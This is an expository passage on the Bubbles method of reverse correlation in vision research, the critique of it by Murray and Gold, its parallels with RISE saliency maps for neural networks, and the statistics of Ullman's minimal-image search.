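Now suppose that the observer needs the eyes and the mouth together. When the eyes show, the mouth also shows a quarter of the time, so accuracy is again 0.61, and the same is true for the mouth. For the nose and the chin it is 0.53, because the eyes and mouth show together on only one trial in sixteen. The map has two modest peaks, and the experimenter could easily conclude that the eyes and the mouth each help a little on their own. An observer for whom each visible part separately raised accuracy by 0.1 would produce nearly the same map, with about 0.63 for the eyes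 and the mouth and 0.55 for the nose and the chin.

If either the eyes or the mouth is enough, both get 0.95, the same value each would get if it were the only part that mattered. But neither is necessary, because the observer can use whichever one is visible.

| What the observer needs | Accuracy when eyes show | When mouth shows | When nose shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
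| Eyes and mouth together | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Either eyes or mouth | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Nothing in particular, but each of the two adds 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

To tell the cases apart, the experimenter has to sort the trials by what was showing in two regions at once.

| What the observer needs | Neither shows | Eyes only | Mouth only | Both show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
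| Eyes and mouth together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Either eyes or mouth | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nothing in particular, but each of the two adds 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

We can compare these rows using a number that statisticians call an interaction. It is the accuracy when both regions show, minus the accuracy with only the eyes and the accuracy with only the mouth, plus the accuracy when neither shows. The interaction is 0 if only the eyes matter or if the two regions help separately, +0.45 if the observer needs both together, and −0.45 if either is enough.

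This is practical with four regions. In 500 trials, the eyes and mouth appear together about 31 times, and the interaction has a standard error of less than 0.1, so the experimenter can easily detect a value of 0.45. But a map with 100 separate locations has 4,950 pairs instead of six. Many of those pairs would rarely appear together, and some would pass any ordinary test by chance. It is more practical to group the locations into a few regions before looking at pairs, although the experimenter then has to make some assumptions about the parts of a face that the method otherwise avoids. If the observer needed to see three regions together, the experimenter would also have to analyze triples.

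The number of bubbles an observer needs is another clue to whether they combine parts. In the invented case, accuracy reaches 75 percent when each region is shown with probability 0.56 if only the eyes matter, 0.75 if the observer needs both parts, and 0.33 if either part is enough. An observer who must combine parts therefore needs more bubbles, but so does one who is bad at the task, and the number alone can't distinguish them.

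This limits the conclusions that the face maps can support. Bonnar and colleagues describe the lowest band as a holistic representation of the face, a skeleton that the higher bands fill in, and Schyns and colleagues describe the information used in the three tasks as both componential and holistic. "Holistic" normally means that people take in the features as a whole, so that an eye counts for more when the mouth is also visible. A map in which the eyes and mouth both score highly fits this, but it fits equally well if people use whichever one is showing, and only an analysis of combinations of features could distinguish the two.

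### What the map measures for a linear observer

The toy observers are easy to analyse because their rules are simple. Murray and Gold worked out what happens with the linear observer of the noise method.

Call the two pictures X and Y, and suppose that a high total leads to the answer "X". The mask multiplies each pixel before the observer sees it. When X is behind the mask, opening a pixel adds the template's weight times the value of X at that pixel, and this helps if the product is positive. When Y is there, opening the pixel adds the weight times the value of Y, and since the right answer now requires a low total, this helps if the product is negative. Taken over both pictures, the help that the observer gets from a pixel is proportional to its weight times the difference between the pictures there. The expected map is:

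B = u + v × [b ∗ b ∗ (T × (X − Y))]

T is the template, and T × (X − Y) is the template multiplied pixel by pixel by the difference between the pictures. ∗ stands for blurring, and b is the shape of a bubble. The constants u and v depend on accuracy and internal noise, among other things. The derivation assumes that the observer gives the two answers equally often, that the total is equally variable for both pictures, and that no single pixel has much influence.

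The Bubbles method blurs the map twice. Each bubble uncovers a whole patch, so its effect on the answer blends the effects of all the pixels in the patch. The experimenter then adds up whole bubbles, not just their centres, which spreads each effect over a patch again. Two equal bell-curve blurs are equivalent to one about 1.4 times as wide. Murray and Gold suspect that this heavy smoothing is the only reason Bubbles seems to need fewer trials than white noise, and that noise with only coarse variations might work as well.

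A more serious loss comes from the difference X − Y. Suppose the observer gives three pixels equal weight. X is one unit lighter than Y at the first pixel, the same at the second and one unit darker at the third, so the products of weight and difference are +1, 0 and −1. In the map, the first pixel lies above the average, the second at the average and the third below it. The experimenter would learn that the first pixel helped the observer and the third misled them. The map would show nothing at the second, although the observer relied on it just as much. A classification image would show equal weights at all three pixels.

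For a linear observer, one can therefore calculate the Bubbles map from the classification image, but not the reverse. For this reason, Murray and Gold call Bubbles superfluous wherever the linear model is adequate.

Gosselin and Schyns answered in *No troubles with bubbles*, and the exchange ended with a rejoinder, *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*, in which Murray and Gold (2004) go through their arguments. Gosselin and Schyns accept the formula but think it matters little, because the linear model is too limited to set standards for research on how people categorize what they see. They also propose recovering the template by making each bubble a single pixel, which removes the blurring, and then dividing the map by X − Y at every pixel where the two pictures differ.

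Murray and Gold concede that the blurring could be undone, though the result would be noisy for fine detail. Recovering the weights is harder, because it requires dividing the measured product by the difference between the pictures. This is impossible where the pictures are the same, and people often use such places. Besides the fixed line in Ahumada's experiment and the gaps between the notched discs, Murray and Gold mention irrelevant locations in tests of attention and moments just before or after the signal in detection tasks. Where the pictures are almost the same, the division magnifies the measurement error so much that the result is useless. If the difference at a pixel is 0.01 and the measured product has an error of 0.05, the recovered weight has an error of 5.

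Murray and Gold are right that a Bubbles map cannot show that an observer used a region that contained no information of its own. But their conclusion that the method is superfluous depends on the linear model, and the invented observers who need both the eyes and the mouth, or can use either, are not linear. Murray and Gold say that if Bubbles is useful at all, it will be for observers like these, and that nobody had worked out what it measures for them. They respond to the criticism that their analysis is narrow by saying that a linear model often works well within a small range of stimuli and that a limited analysis is better than none. That justifies the analysis, but it does not show how much of it applies to naming a face.

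### Whether the bubbles change what people do

Murray and Gold think a more serious problem is that people who see only fragments of an image may settle for using whatever is visible. The map would then accurately describe behaviour that occurs only in Bubbles experiments.

Gosselin and Schyns had foreseen this and checked for it in their 2001 paper. They compared how well people identified whole faces, faces reduced to the diagnostic regions, and faces reduced to the remaining regions. Over a range of viewing times, people did about as well with the diagnostic regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the remaining regions. Gosselin and Schyns took this to mean that the diagnostic regions were the ones people use to identify a whole face.

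Murray and Gold point out that all three kinds of picture had the same total contrast energy, which is the sum of the squared differences from the background. The diagnostic regions therefore had higher contrast when shown alone than as part of the whole face. People did slightly but consistently better with the diagnostic regions than with the whole face, and Gosselin and Schyns themselves attributed this to the extra contrast. If the local contrast had been equal, people might have done worse with the diagnostic regions alone, perhaps much worse.

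The check shows that the diagnostic regions are sufficient, but even a perfect match in accuracy would be weak evidence of which features people normally use. If a picture keeps several redundant features, people can be equally accurate whichever of them they usually rely on. People might also gain some accuracy from seeing the rest of a whole face but lose the same amount because neighbouring parts interfere with one another.

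To show that the problem is real, Murray and Gold repeated Gold and colleagues' fat-or-thin experiment with the four notched discs. Three students at the University of Texas viewed the discs through bubbles with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, for a fifth of a second at a time, in two or three one-hour sessions. The program added bubbles after an error and removed some after two correct answers in a row. This procedure settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50 percent, which means an accuracy of √0.5, or about 71 percent. The students needed about 30 bubbles on average to reach that accuracy.

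The clearest change came when all the notches faced the same way, so that nobody saw a square. In the noise experiments, Gold's three observers and five more whom Murray tested later each used a single disc. With bubbles, all three students used two or three discs. If the method made no difference, the chance that the three people who used several discs would be the three who saw bubbles is 1 in 165.

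When the notches faced inwards, one of the three students used only one disc, whereas everyone in the noise experiments had used one or two whole sides of the illusory square. The maps were also necessarily blank between the discs, because a bubble over an empty part of the screen uncovers nothing and so can't affect the answer. The Bubbles maps alone therefore couldn't show that people use the illusory edges.

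The comparison is between different people, and the discs were rotated by 10 degrees instead of 1.75, which made the difference between fat and thin much larger. Murray and Gold say they got the same classification images with rotations of up to 8 degrees, so the size of the rotation is an unlikely explanation. They also used their formula to calculate the maps that Gold's observers would have produced with bubbles if they had kept to their usual strategy. These maps showed only one disc when the notches faced the same way, so the extra discs in the students' maps don't come from the way the method computes its averages.

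Experiments with letters provide similar evidence about spatial frequency. Murray and Gold cite an experiment by Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999) in which people saw letters in one narrow frequency band at a time and could identify them from whichever band was shown. When Solomon and Pelli (1994) showed whole letters, people used only one narrow band. The bubbles in the Glasgow experiment sampled different bands, so several bands may have turned out to be useful because people were able to use them, even if they would have relied on only one when shown a whole face.

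The opposite explanation is that white noise disrupts people's strategies and bubbles reveal them. Murray and Gold give three reasons to doubt it. First, noise leaves the whole picture in place, so it gives people no obvious reason to switch from one part to another. Second, vision is itself noisy, so adding some noise to the image makes an existing difficulty worse without creating a new kind of task. Third, the contrast energy that people need rises linearly with the power of the noise, in the task with the discs as in nearly every other. An observer who kept the same template and the same internal noise would produce this straight line, while one who changed strategy as the noise grew would generally produce a curve.

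In their answer, Gosselin and Schyns compared the two methods on a face task and found that people used roughly similar strategies with both. Murray and Gold object to how they calculated the classification images. The task had many faces but only two answers, and an observer in such a task probably holds a separate template for each face. The experimenter therefore has to compute a classification image for each combination of face and answer, but Gosselin and Schyns added up all the noise fields that went with each answer. Murray and Gold also object that showing bubbles do no harm in one task doesn't refute evidence that they do harm in another.

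Gosselin and Schyns also argue that people are used to seeing objects partly covered. Murray and Gold reply that a tree or a table usually hides one large piece of a person, and that nobody normally has to recognize a face through 25 small holes. That seems fair, but it shows only that bubbles are unusual, not that they change anything.

Gosselin and Schyns also made a measurement analogous to the straight-line one. They found that people needed less contrast as the number of bubbles increased, so that the contrast energy reaching the screen stayed the same. Murray and Gold find it plausible that this indicates a constant strategy, but say that researchers had proved this for white noise and not for bubbles. The experiment also used 400 to 700 very small bubbles, whereas earlier ones had used about 25 larger ones. With so many small bubbles, part of every feature shows on every trial, so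 people have little reason to switch between features.

The two sides nearly agreed on this point. Murray and Gold had proposed replacing the bubbles with noise that multiplies the contrast of each pixel by a random number close to 1, for example with a standard deviation of 0.1. The whole picture then stays visible, with slightly more contrast in some parts than in others. For a linear observer, the map would contain the same information as an ordinary Bubbles map. Using many tiny bubbles has a similar effect, and Murray and Gold accept that this version is less likely to disrupt people's strategies. However, each part of the picture changes very little from trial to trial, so its effect on the answer is harder to detect. In both versions, an empty region still contributes nothing to the map.

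Neither side had tested whether recognizing a face through bubbles depends on the same ability as recognizing a whole one. Many researchers believe that people perceive faces as indivisible wholes, which would make bubbles an especially disruptive way to show them. If bubbles force people to look at faces in an unfamiliar way, someone who is very good at recognizing whole faces should have no particular advantage when only pieces show. Royer, Blais and colleagues (2015), in *When less is more*, measured both abilities in the same people.

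People who were better with whole faces needed fewer bubbles. The correlation between ability and the number of bubbles was −0.79, so each accounted for about 62 percent of the variation in the other. People who are quick or attentive might do well at both, so Royer and colleagues also controlled for general visual and cognitive ability, and the correlation was still −0.72. They conclude that the way people process faces is largely insensitive to how much of the face is missing.

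The correlation makes it hard to argue that recognizing bubbled faces takes an unrelated skill. It is weaker evidence about which regions people use, because a change that everybody makes doesn't affect a correlation between scores. Suppose that everyone relies on the eyes in a whole face and switches to the mouth when the bubbles don't reveal the eyes. If the people who are best at recognizing eyes are also best at recognizing mouths, the scores would correlate just as strongly, but the map would show the mouth as more important than it is in a whole face. Gosselin, who co-invented the method, was one of the researchers, but that is no reason to doubt the figures.

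For faces, a narrower form of Murray and Gold's objection still holds. The Bubbles maps show which regions help people when other regions are hidden, and people probably process these regions with the skills they use on whole faces. However, the maps do not establish that people use all of these regions when they see the whole face. An analysis of pairs would show where this is most doubtful. If two regions have a strongly negative interaction, people can substitute one for the other, so they may use only one when they see the whole face.

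## Revealing random patches to a neural network

The Bubbles calculation works just as well with a network's confidence scores as with right and wrong answers. The best-known method of this kind is RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). It covers a photograph with thousands of random masks in turn and records the network's confidence in one label under each mask. Averaging the masks, weighted by these scores, gives an attribution map for that label.

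### The shared formula

Let Mᵢ(x) be the value of mask i at point x, and let rᵢ be 1 if the observer answered correctly on trial i and 0 otherwise. Multiplying each mask by rᵢ drops the error trials from the sum, so the Bubbles map is:

P(x) = Σ rᵢ Mᵢ(x) / Σ Mᵢ(x)

The RISE map is:

S(x) = Σ fᵢ Mᵢ(x) / (N × E[M(x)])

Here fᵢ is the network's confidence in the chosen label when mask i covers the photograph, N is the number of masks, and E[M(x)] is the average visibility of x expected from the mask-making procedure. Over many masks, the total visibility of x approaches N × E[M(x)], so the two denominators agree. The only other difference is that r is either 0 or 1, while f can take any value in between. Both maps estimate the average product of response and visibility, divided by the average visibility.

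Petsiuk and colleagues start from a simpler definition, in which a pixel's importance is the average score over all masks that leave it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this definition matches the formula exactly only if every mask value is 0 or 1. RISE masks have soft edges, as bubbles do, so the match is approximate.

We can also write the shared quantity as a baseline plus an effect:

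E[r × M(x)] / E[M(x)] = E[r] + Cov(r, M(x)) / E[M(x)]

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the response tended to be higher when x was more visible. A point with no influence has a value equal to the average response. In a Bubbles experiment this is the target accuracy, about 0.75. In RISE it is the average confidence over the masked versions of one photograph, which can be high or low. A value of 0.4 is evidence for the label if the average is 0.2, and evidence against it if the average is 0.6. Software that stretches each heatmap to the full range of colours hides whether a value is above or below the average, and can make a nearly flat map appear to have a strong peak.

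The difference in denominators also affects how noisy the maps are when the number of masks is finite. Suppose that the average confidence is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each of 8,000 all-or-nothing masks shows a given pixel half the time. If the pixel has no influence, its value in the RISE map has a standard error of about 0.006. Dividing by how often the pixel was actually shown, as Bubbles does, reduces this to about 0.003. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy, and show some with background noise. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review that still presents RISE as a standard method, calls its maps "noise-free", but they are smooth because the masks are smooth, not because they lack noise.

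To make a mask, RISE opens or closes each cell of a 7 by 7 grid with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring cells into each other, and cuts out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid masking each pixel independently because slight changes in pixel values can cause large changes in a network's score, and because there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. By the rule of about 14 trials per pixel for a linear observer, 50,176 separate pixels would take about 700,000 masks, and 49 cells would take about 700. The resulting map is coarse because each cell is 32 pixels wide, so an eagle's eye 10 pixels across will appear as a blob covering much of the head.

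The experimenter can make a RISE map for any label, including a wrong one, so RISE can help explain mistakes that a Bubbles map based on correct answers cannot. When ResNet-50 gave some confidence to "cow" for a photograph of several sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

The response can also come from a network that isn't a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues also masked a photograph of a horse and carriage and recorded the probability that a captioning network gave to each word. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2021) extends RISE to networks that draw boxes around objects. It weights each mask by the similarity between the original detection and the detections in the masked picture.

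### Whether RISE descends from Bubbles

Although the formulas are very similar, RISE's 33 references include neither Bubbles nor any work on reverse correlation. They include *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which reports Zeiler and Fergus's experiment with a sliding grey square, but that paper cites no such work either. Bubbles is therefore a precedent for RISE with no documented influence on it.

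Some early network researchers did borrow from studies of vision, though from different ones. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) simplified pictures while a network could still classify them, an idea they credit to Biederman's review of how people recognize simplified images and Tanaka's work on cells in the visual cortex. They also placed a small random patch at about 5,000 positions on each picture and recorded how the responses of single units inside the network changed. In a late layer of a scene-recognition network, a unit could in theory respond to an area 195 pixels wide, but the area that affected it was about 72 pixels wide on average.

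In *BubbLeNet*, Matzen and Snavely (2015) cite Gosselin and Schyns and say that psychologists' use of bubbles inspired them. They also build on work by Deng and colleagues, who had people use bubbles to pick out the details that distinguish similar categories. Matzen and Snavely search for the best position for a single bubble instead of averaging over random masks. They start the bubble at each of 128 random places, move it step by step towards positions where the network does better on the correct label, and keep the best result. This finds the small region that comes closest to being sufficient on its own. For birds, this region was often the head, though for some species, such as the roadrunner, it was the body.

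The sliding square tests for necessary evidence instead. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's examples, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the network's confidence in "Pomeranian" and changed its answer to "tennis ball", because there was a ball in the picture. Matzen and Snavely object that in a scene such as a bookshop, the square may make no difference wherever it is placed, because plenty of shelves remain visible. RISE falls between the two methods because it hides about half the picture on each trial, so other copies of a useful feature are sometimes hidden and sometimes not.

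### What changes when the observer is a network

The most obvious difference from experiments on people is the larger number of trials. For *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) used Bubbles to test people on 40 photographs of objects, showing each through 20 bubbles on a grey background. This took about 36,000 trials, or 900 per photograph, and they call the method impractical for large studies. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph with the network VGG16 and 8,000 with ResNet-50. They describe RISE as computationally heavy, because some other methods need only one or two passes through the network.

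The order of the masks does not matter either, because a network's weights stay fixed during the test, whereas people change with practice, as the participants in Vinette and colleagues' experiment did.

RISE opens half the grid for every photograph, whereas Bubbles adjusts the amount to the observer's accuracy. The fixed amount can make useful regions hard to identify. Suppose that an eagle photograph has five useful regions, and that the network is fully confident if any of them is visible and not at all confident if none is. With each region open half the time, the average confidence is 0.97. A useful region scores 1 and an irrelevant one scores 0.97, a difference that is easy to miss. If each region were open 24 percent of the time, the average would be about 0.75, and useful regions would score about 0.25 higher than irrelevant ones. For a photograph that the network recognizes only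 when nearly all of it is visible, half the grid is too little, and confidence is close to zero for almost every mask. A simple remedy is to try several densities, since a network can run the extra trials quickly. *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black Box Model* (2020) adapts the sampling as the test proceeds.

The maps also differ in scope. Bonnar and colleagues could combine results across people and photographs into one map for each task because the mouth was in about the same place in every photograph. A RISE map describes one network's score for one label on one photograph. If the eagle's beak is bright in the map, the beak mattered in that photograph, but the network may rely on the sky in the next one. To make a claim about eagles in general, the experimenter has to compute maps for many photographs and match up the parts, since the beaks will be in different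 places.

Pooling data from several people also lets the experimenter test whether an effect would appear in new participants. With a single network there is no population of participants, so chance variation comes only from the masks. The experimenter can measure this variation by shuffling the scores among the masks many times and recomputing the map each time, to see how high the peaks rise when visibility and confidence are unrelated.

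### What goes in the hidden parts

What replaces the hidden parts of a picture can change the map a great deal. Bubbles experiments usually use grey, while RISE multiplies the pixel values by the mask, so hidden pixels become zero. Zero is black if the values run from black to white, but it is an average colour if the program has first subtracted the average, as programs for these networks often do.

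A linear network shows why. For a pixel with value I, fill value b and mask value M, the network receives b + M × (I − b). The network's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so fully revealing a pixel changes the score by that pixel's weight times (I − b). Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a pixel on a black sheep has a value of 0.1. Suppose also that dark pixels count towards "cow", so the pixel's weight for that label is −1.

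| Fill | Change in the "cow" score when the pixel shows |
|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.1 |
| Grey (0.5) | +0.4 |
| White (1) | +0.9 |

The black wool is evidence for "cow" when the fill is grey or white, but weak evidence against it when the fill is black, because the fill is then even darker than the wool. If the pixel matched the fill exactly, its score would be zero, however large its weight. All of these results are valid because each compares the wool with whatever replaced it, so interpreting a heatmap fully requires knowing its fill value.

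The more serious problem is that the masked picture may be unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a network may label "balloon" because of its outline. The map for "balloon" would then reflect the shape of the hole in the mask rather than the content of the photograph.

Matzen and Snavely measured how badly masking can affect a network by keeping one bubble of a photograph clear and replacing the rest with a blurred grey version. GoogLeNet, a classifier that identified 200 species of birds with 81.0 percent accuracy on whole photographs, scored 3.5 percent when the bubble was in a random place. After further training on a mixture of whole and masked photographs, it reached 40.3 percent on the masked ones. The masked photographs therefore contained enough information to name the species far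 more often, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. The loss was smaller for AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet photographs. It was right 57.4 percent of the time on whole photographs and 27.0 percent on masked ones when the bubble was in the place that made it most confident.

Training a network further on masked images makes the masks familiar, but it also changes the network. GoogLeNet's accuracy on whole bird photographs fell from 81.0 to 73.7 percent after retraining, and the retrained network may use different parts of the bird. To check this, Matzen and Snavely tested the original networks with the regions most useful to the retrained networks covered. Accuracy fell much more than when they covered random regions, so these regions mattered to the original networks too, though this doesn't show that they were the most important ones.

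Blurring the hidden parts avoids hard outlines but leaves the coarse shading. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, a good classifier can usually recover the missing detail from that shading and the surroundings. If the network recognizes an eagle by its overall shape, a map made with a blurred fill may show nothing, because blurring doesn't hide the shape. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with both people and networks that instead fill the hidden parts with a phase-scrambled pattern, in which the striped components of a picture remain but no longer line up to form objects.

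To test whether the fill affects the result, the experimenter can compare maps made with grey, black and blurred fills. Each fill should use the same set of masks, so that random differences between masks don't add to the differences between maps. A second set of masks with one of the fills shows how much two maps differ by chance. If two grey maps correlate at 0.95 and a grey map correlates with a black one at only 0.6, the fill has changed the result. It also helps to put the masks over a blank picture and record the score for the same label. Any pattern in that map must come from the masks, since there is nothing behind them.

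If a beak stands out with every fill, its score probably doesn't depend on the fill's colour. A region that stands out only against black may be an artefact of the black fill. A region that stands out with every fill except blur may matter for its coarse shading, which blur preserves. Even agreement between all the fills doesn't prove that the network uses the region in whole photographs. Every fill hides part of the picture, and the network may switch to whatever remains visible, as Murray and Gold feared that people do.

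The fill also affects the scores that researchers use to judge attribution maps. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a deletion score and an insertion score. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in order of importance and measure the area under the curve of the network's confidence. A low area means the map found the pixels that mattered. For the insertion score, they add the pixels back in the same order, and a high area is better. They replaced deleted pixels with a constant value but started the insertion test from a blurred picture, partly because blurring raised the insertion scores of every method they tested. On ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. The next-best method, LIME, which hides random segments of a picture and fits a linear model to the results, had 0.122 and 0.694.

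These results are good evidence that RISE ranks pixels well under those conditions. But the deletion test changes pixels much as the masks that produced the map did. If a network responds to the fill itself, the same error can affect both the map and the test, so the test can fail to reveal it.

### Bubbles on a face-recognition network

*Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (Xu, Garrod and colleagues, 2018) applied Bubbles itself to a neural network. The group, which included Schyns, one of the inventors of Bubbles, trained a small ten-layer ResNet on more than 15 million computer-generated pictures of 2,000 invented people, varying their age, expression, pose and lighting. The network correctly identified 99 percent of the test pictures, and every face seen straight on.

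As in the human experiments, Xu and colleagues split each face into five frequency bands and put bubbles over each. They ran 12,000 trials at each of ten densities, from 200 to 2,000 bubbles, for a total of 120,000 trials, compared with the 7,500 that Bonnar and colleagues analysed for each task. Although the network produced confidence scores, Xu and colleagues recorded only whether its answer was right.

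They replaced the ratio P with the mutual information between each pixel's visibility and the correctness of the answer. This measures how much knowing whether the pixel was visible reduces the uncertainty about whether the network was right. For weak effects it is roughly proportional to the square of the correlation, so a pixel that misleads the network can score as high as one that helps it.

The network used nothing specific in the finest band. It used details of the eyebrows and nose in the next band, the centre of the face in the third, and most of the face in the two coarsest. Xu and colleagues say that these results partly overlap with the earlier ones for people. They also compared the results with a class activation map, which is calculated from the network's last convolutional layer with the whole image visible. The map highlighted similar regions, though its grid was only 7 by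 7 and it did not separate the bands. Because the map doesn't involve bubbles, this agreement suggests that the bubbles did not cause the pattern.

The broad regions in the coarse bands are harder to interpret. With more bubbles, every pixel is visible more often and the network is right more often. If the experimenter pools trials with different bubble densities, even a useless pixel will therefore be associated with correct answers. Analysing each density separately avoids this, but Xu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ten densities.

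Xu and colleagues also tested the bands without bubbles. Removing the finest band left accuracy at 97 percent, but removing the finest two reduced it to 16 percent, and any single band alone was nearly useless. They conclude that the network draws on all the bands, and increasingly on the coarse ones, while people rely mainly on the middle ones. However, the network had trained only on faces with every band present, so some of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar look of the filtered pictures, as it did for Matzen and Snavely's birds. Further training on filtered faces would help to show how much.

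Some of the same researchers then went back to adding noise and left whole faces visible. *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) cites Bubbles as a precedent but uses no apertures. The researchers randomly varied the numbers their program used to generate each face, changing either its three-dimensional shape or its surface texture. They made 10,000 variations of each kind for each of two identities.

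Changing a face's shape left accuracy at 100 percent, while changing its texture reduced accuracy by about 55 percent. Even when the shape noise was five times as strong as the variation that defined each identity, the network gave the original name to 97 percent of the distorted faces for one identity and 94 percent for the other, though many of these faces were grotesque. People, by contrast, tend to see a different person when the shape changes but not when the texture does, according to earlier studies that the researchers cite.

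The experiment also shows that a confidence score can reveal influences too weak to change the network's answer. With shape noise of ordinary strength, the network answered correctly every time, so a map based on right and wrong answers would have been blank. The researchers instead measured the strength of the network's output for the correct identity. It varied with the shape of the jaw, mouth and forehead for one face, and with the shape of the cheeks for the other.

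Unfamiliar pictures are less likely to explain this result than the results of the tests with missing bands. Unfamiliarity normally makes a network fail, but this one kept giving the original name to faces far outside its training data. But the method needs a program that can generate the picture from a list of adjustable numbers, which isn't available for an ordinary photograph of an eagle.

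## Searching for the smallest fragment people can recognize

A Bubbles map shows which regions of a picture help people, but not how little of the picture they need to recognize it. Ullman and colleagues looked for this minimum by cutting pictures down until people could no longer name the object shown. They started with ten grayscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, including an eagle, a horse, a ship and a man's suit.

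The researchers measured a picture's size in image samples, the number of separate values needed to represent it at a given sharpness. The starting pictures were 50 by 50 samples. Before showing each fragment, they enlarged it to 100 by 100 pixels with a smooth interpolation that adds no detail. A fragment 15 samples across therefore looked large and blurred, and its size on the screen did not make it hard to recognize.

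### The search step by step

The search treats each picture in the same way:

1. Take a fragment that at least half of its viewers recognize, beginning with the whole picture.
2. Make five reduced versions. Four of them crop the fragment by 20 percent towards one of its corners, and the fifth keeps the whole fragment but lowers its resolution by 20 percent.
3. Show each version to people who have not seen any other version of the same picture.
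4. Repeat from step 2 with every version that at least half of the viewers recognize.
5. If none of the five passes, stop. The fragment is a minimal image, and the five versions are its sub-minimal images.

The original papers call a minimal image a MIRC, short for "minimal recognizable configuration". The search follows every version that passes the recognition test, so one starting image can lead to many minimal images. Ullman's lecture slides, *Minimal Images Class*, give averages of 16.9 minimal images per object class and about 15 samples across per image. Some showed a small part of the object in detail, while others showed more of it at low resolution.

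Each person could see only one version of a picture, because someone who has just recognized a horse's head knows what to look for and will probably recognize a smaller piece of it. This rule meant that the experiment needed many people. The search covered 3,553 fragments, and 30 viewers per fragment makes about 107,000 answers. Each person could give at most ten answers, one for each picture, so the study needed at least about 10,700 people. Ullman and colleagues recruited about 14,000 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

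*Full interpretation of minimal images* (Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman, 2017) reproduces several of the results. In one pair, with 30 viewers for each image, 28 (93 percent) recognized the minimal image and one (3 percent) recognized a sub-minimal image made from it. Because most viewers recognized the minimal image, the researchers tested its five reduced versions. Fewer than half of viewers recognized each of these, so the search stopped there.

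Sampling error can't explain a difference of this size. If 28 of 30 people recognize a fragment, the true rate is probably between 0.79 and 0.98, and if only one does, it is probably between 0.01 and 0.17. Any criterion from 5 to 93 percent would separate the two fragments, which helps explain why the researchers found that their results hardly depended on the choice of 50 percent. The choice matters more for a pair like the one from the man's suit, where recognition fell from 64 to 3 percent, because the larger fragment would have failed a criterion of 70 percent.

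Ullman and colleagues describe the change from a minimal to a sub-minimal image as minute, which is debatable. If the 20 percent reduction applies to both width and height, a fragment of 15 by 15 samples shrinks to 12 by 12, or from 225 samples to 144, a loss of 36 percent. It is still surprising that the remaining 64 percent can be almost useless to viewers when nearly all of them could recognize the whole fragment.

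### How much of the gap comes from selection

The recognition gap is the recognition rate on a minimal image minus the rate on its sub-minimal image. Each minimal image has five sub-minimal images, and Ullman and colleagues used the one with the lowest rate. The gap averaged 0.57 over their search. Funke and colleagues quote a higher human figure, 0.71, from the part of Ullman's study that compared people with computer models, whose recognition fell much less on the same fragments. Both figures use the sub-minimal image with the lowest rate, so the averages must cover different sets of fragments.

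The search would produce a gap in measured recognition rates between minimal images and their reduced versions even if cropping had no effect. It accepts a fragment as minimal only if its measured rate is at least half and the rates of all five reduced versions are below half. This rule favors fragments that scored high by chance and whose reduced versions scored low by chance, which widens the gap.

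To see by how much, suppose every fragment has a true recognition rate of 0.5 and 30 people view each one. The number who recognize a fragment then averages 15, with a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 2.7. The table gives the averages, calculated from the binomial distribution, for fragments that meet the search's conditions.

| Fragment | Average number correct out of 30 | Rate |
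|---|---|---|
| Minimal image (at least 15 correct) | 16.9 | 0.56 |
| A typical sub-minimal image (at most 14 correct) | 12.5 | 0.42 |
| The best of five sub-minimal images | 13.8 | 0.46 |
| The worst of five sub-minimal images | 10.5 | 0.35 |

The expected gap is 0.56 − 0.35, or about 0.21, even though the true gap is zero. When Funke and colleagues ran a similar search on a network, they used the best of the five versions. With 30 viewers per fragment, doing the same would reduce the gap expected by chance to about 0.10.

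A gap of 0.21 is much smaller than 0.57 or 0.71, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Chance would also rarely produce a minimal image. If all the true rates were 0.5, all five reduced versions would fall below half for only about 1.4 percent of the fragments that passed.

Selection has the most effect when the true rates are close to the criterion, so subtracting 0.21 from the published gap of 0.71 would be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 0.80 for the minimal image and 0.15 for each of its five reduced versions. The measured rates would then almost never land on the wrong side of 50 percent. The only remaining bias would come from choosing the worst of the five, whose measured rate would average about 0.08, so a true gap of 0.65 would appear as 0.72. The drop in recognition is therefore real, but the published gap probably overstates it somewhat, and more so if the researchers chose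 the pairs for the model comparison partly because their gaps were large.

The simplest remedy is to show the same pairs to new viewers, whose answers had no part in choosing them. Ben-Yosef and colleagues instead searched new pictures and found average drops of 0.75 for horses' heads and 0.74 for men in suits. The drop is therefore not limited to the original ten pictures, but they selected the new pairs in a similar way.

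### Whether everyone fails at the same point

In Weizmann USA's *Less Than Meets the Eye*, a popular account of the study, Ullman says that after a tiny loss of detail "everybody suddenly loses the ability to identify the object". He takes this sharp drop as a hint that recognition is hardwired and works the same way in everyone, whatever their experience.

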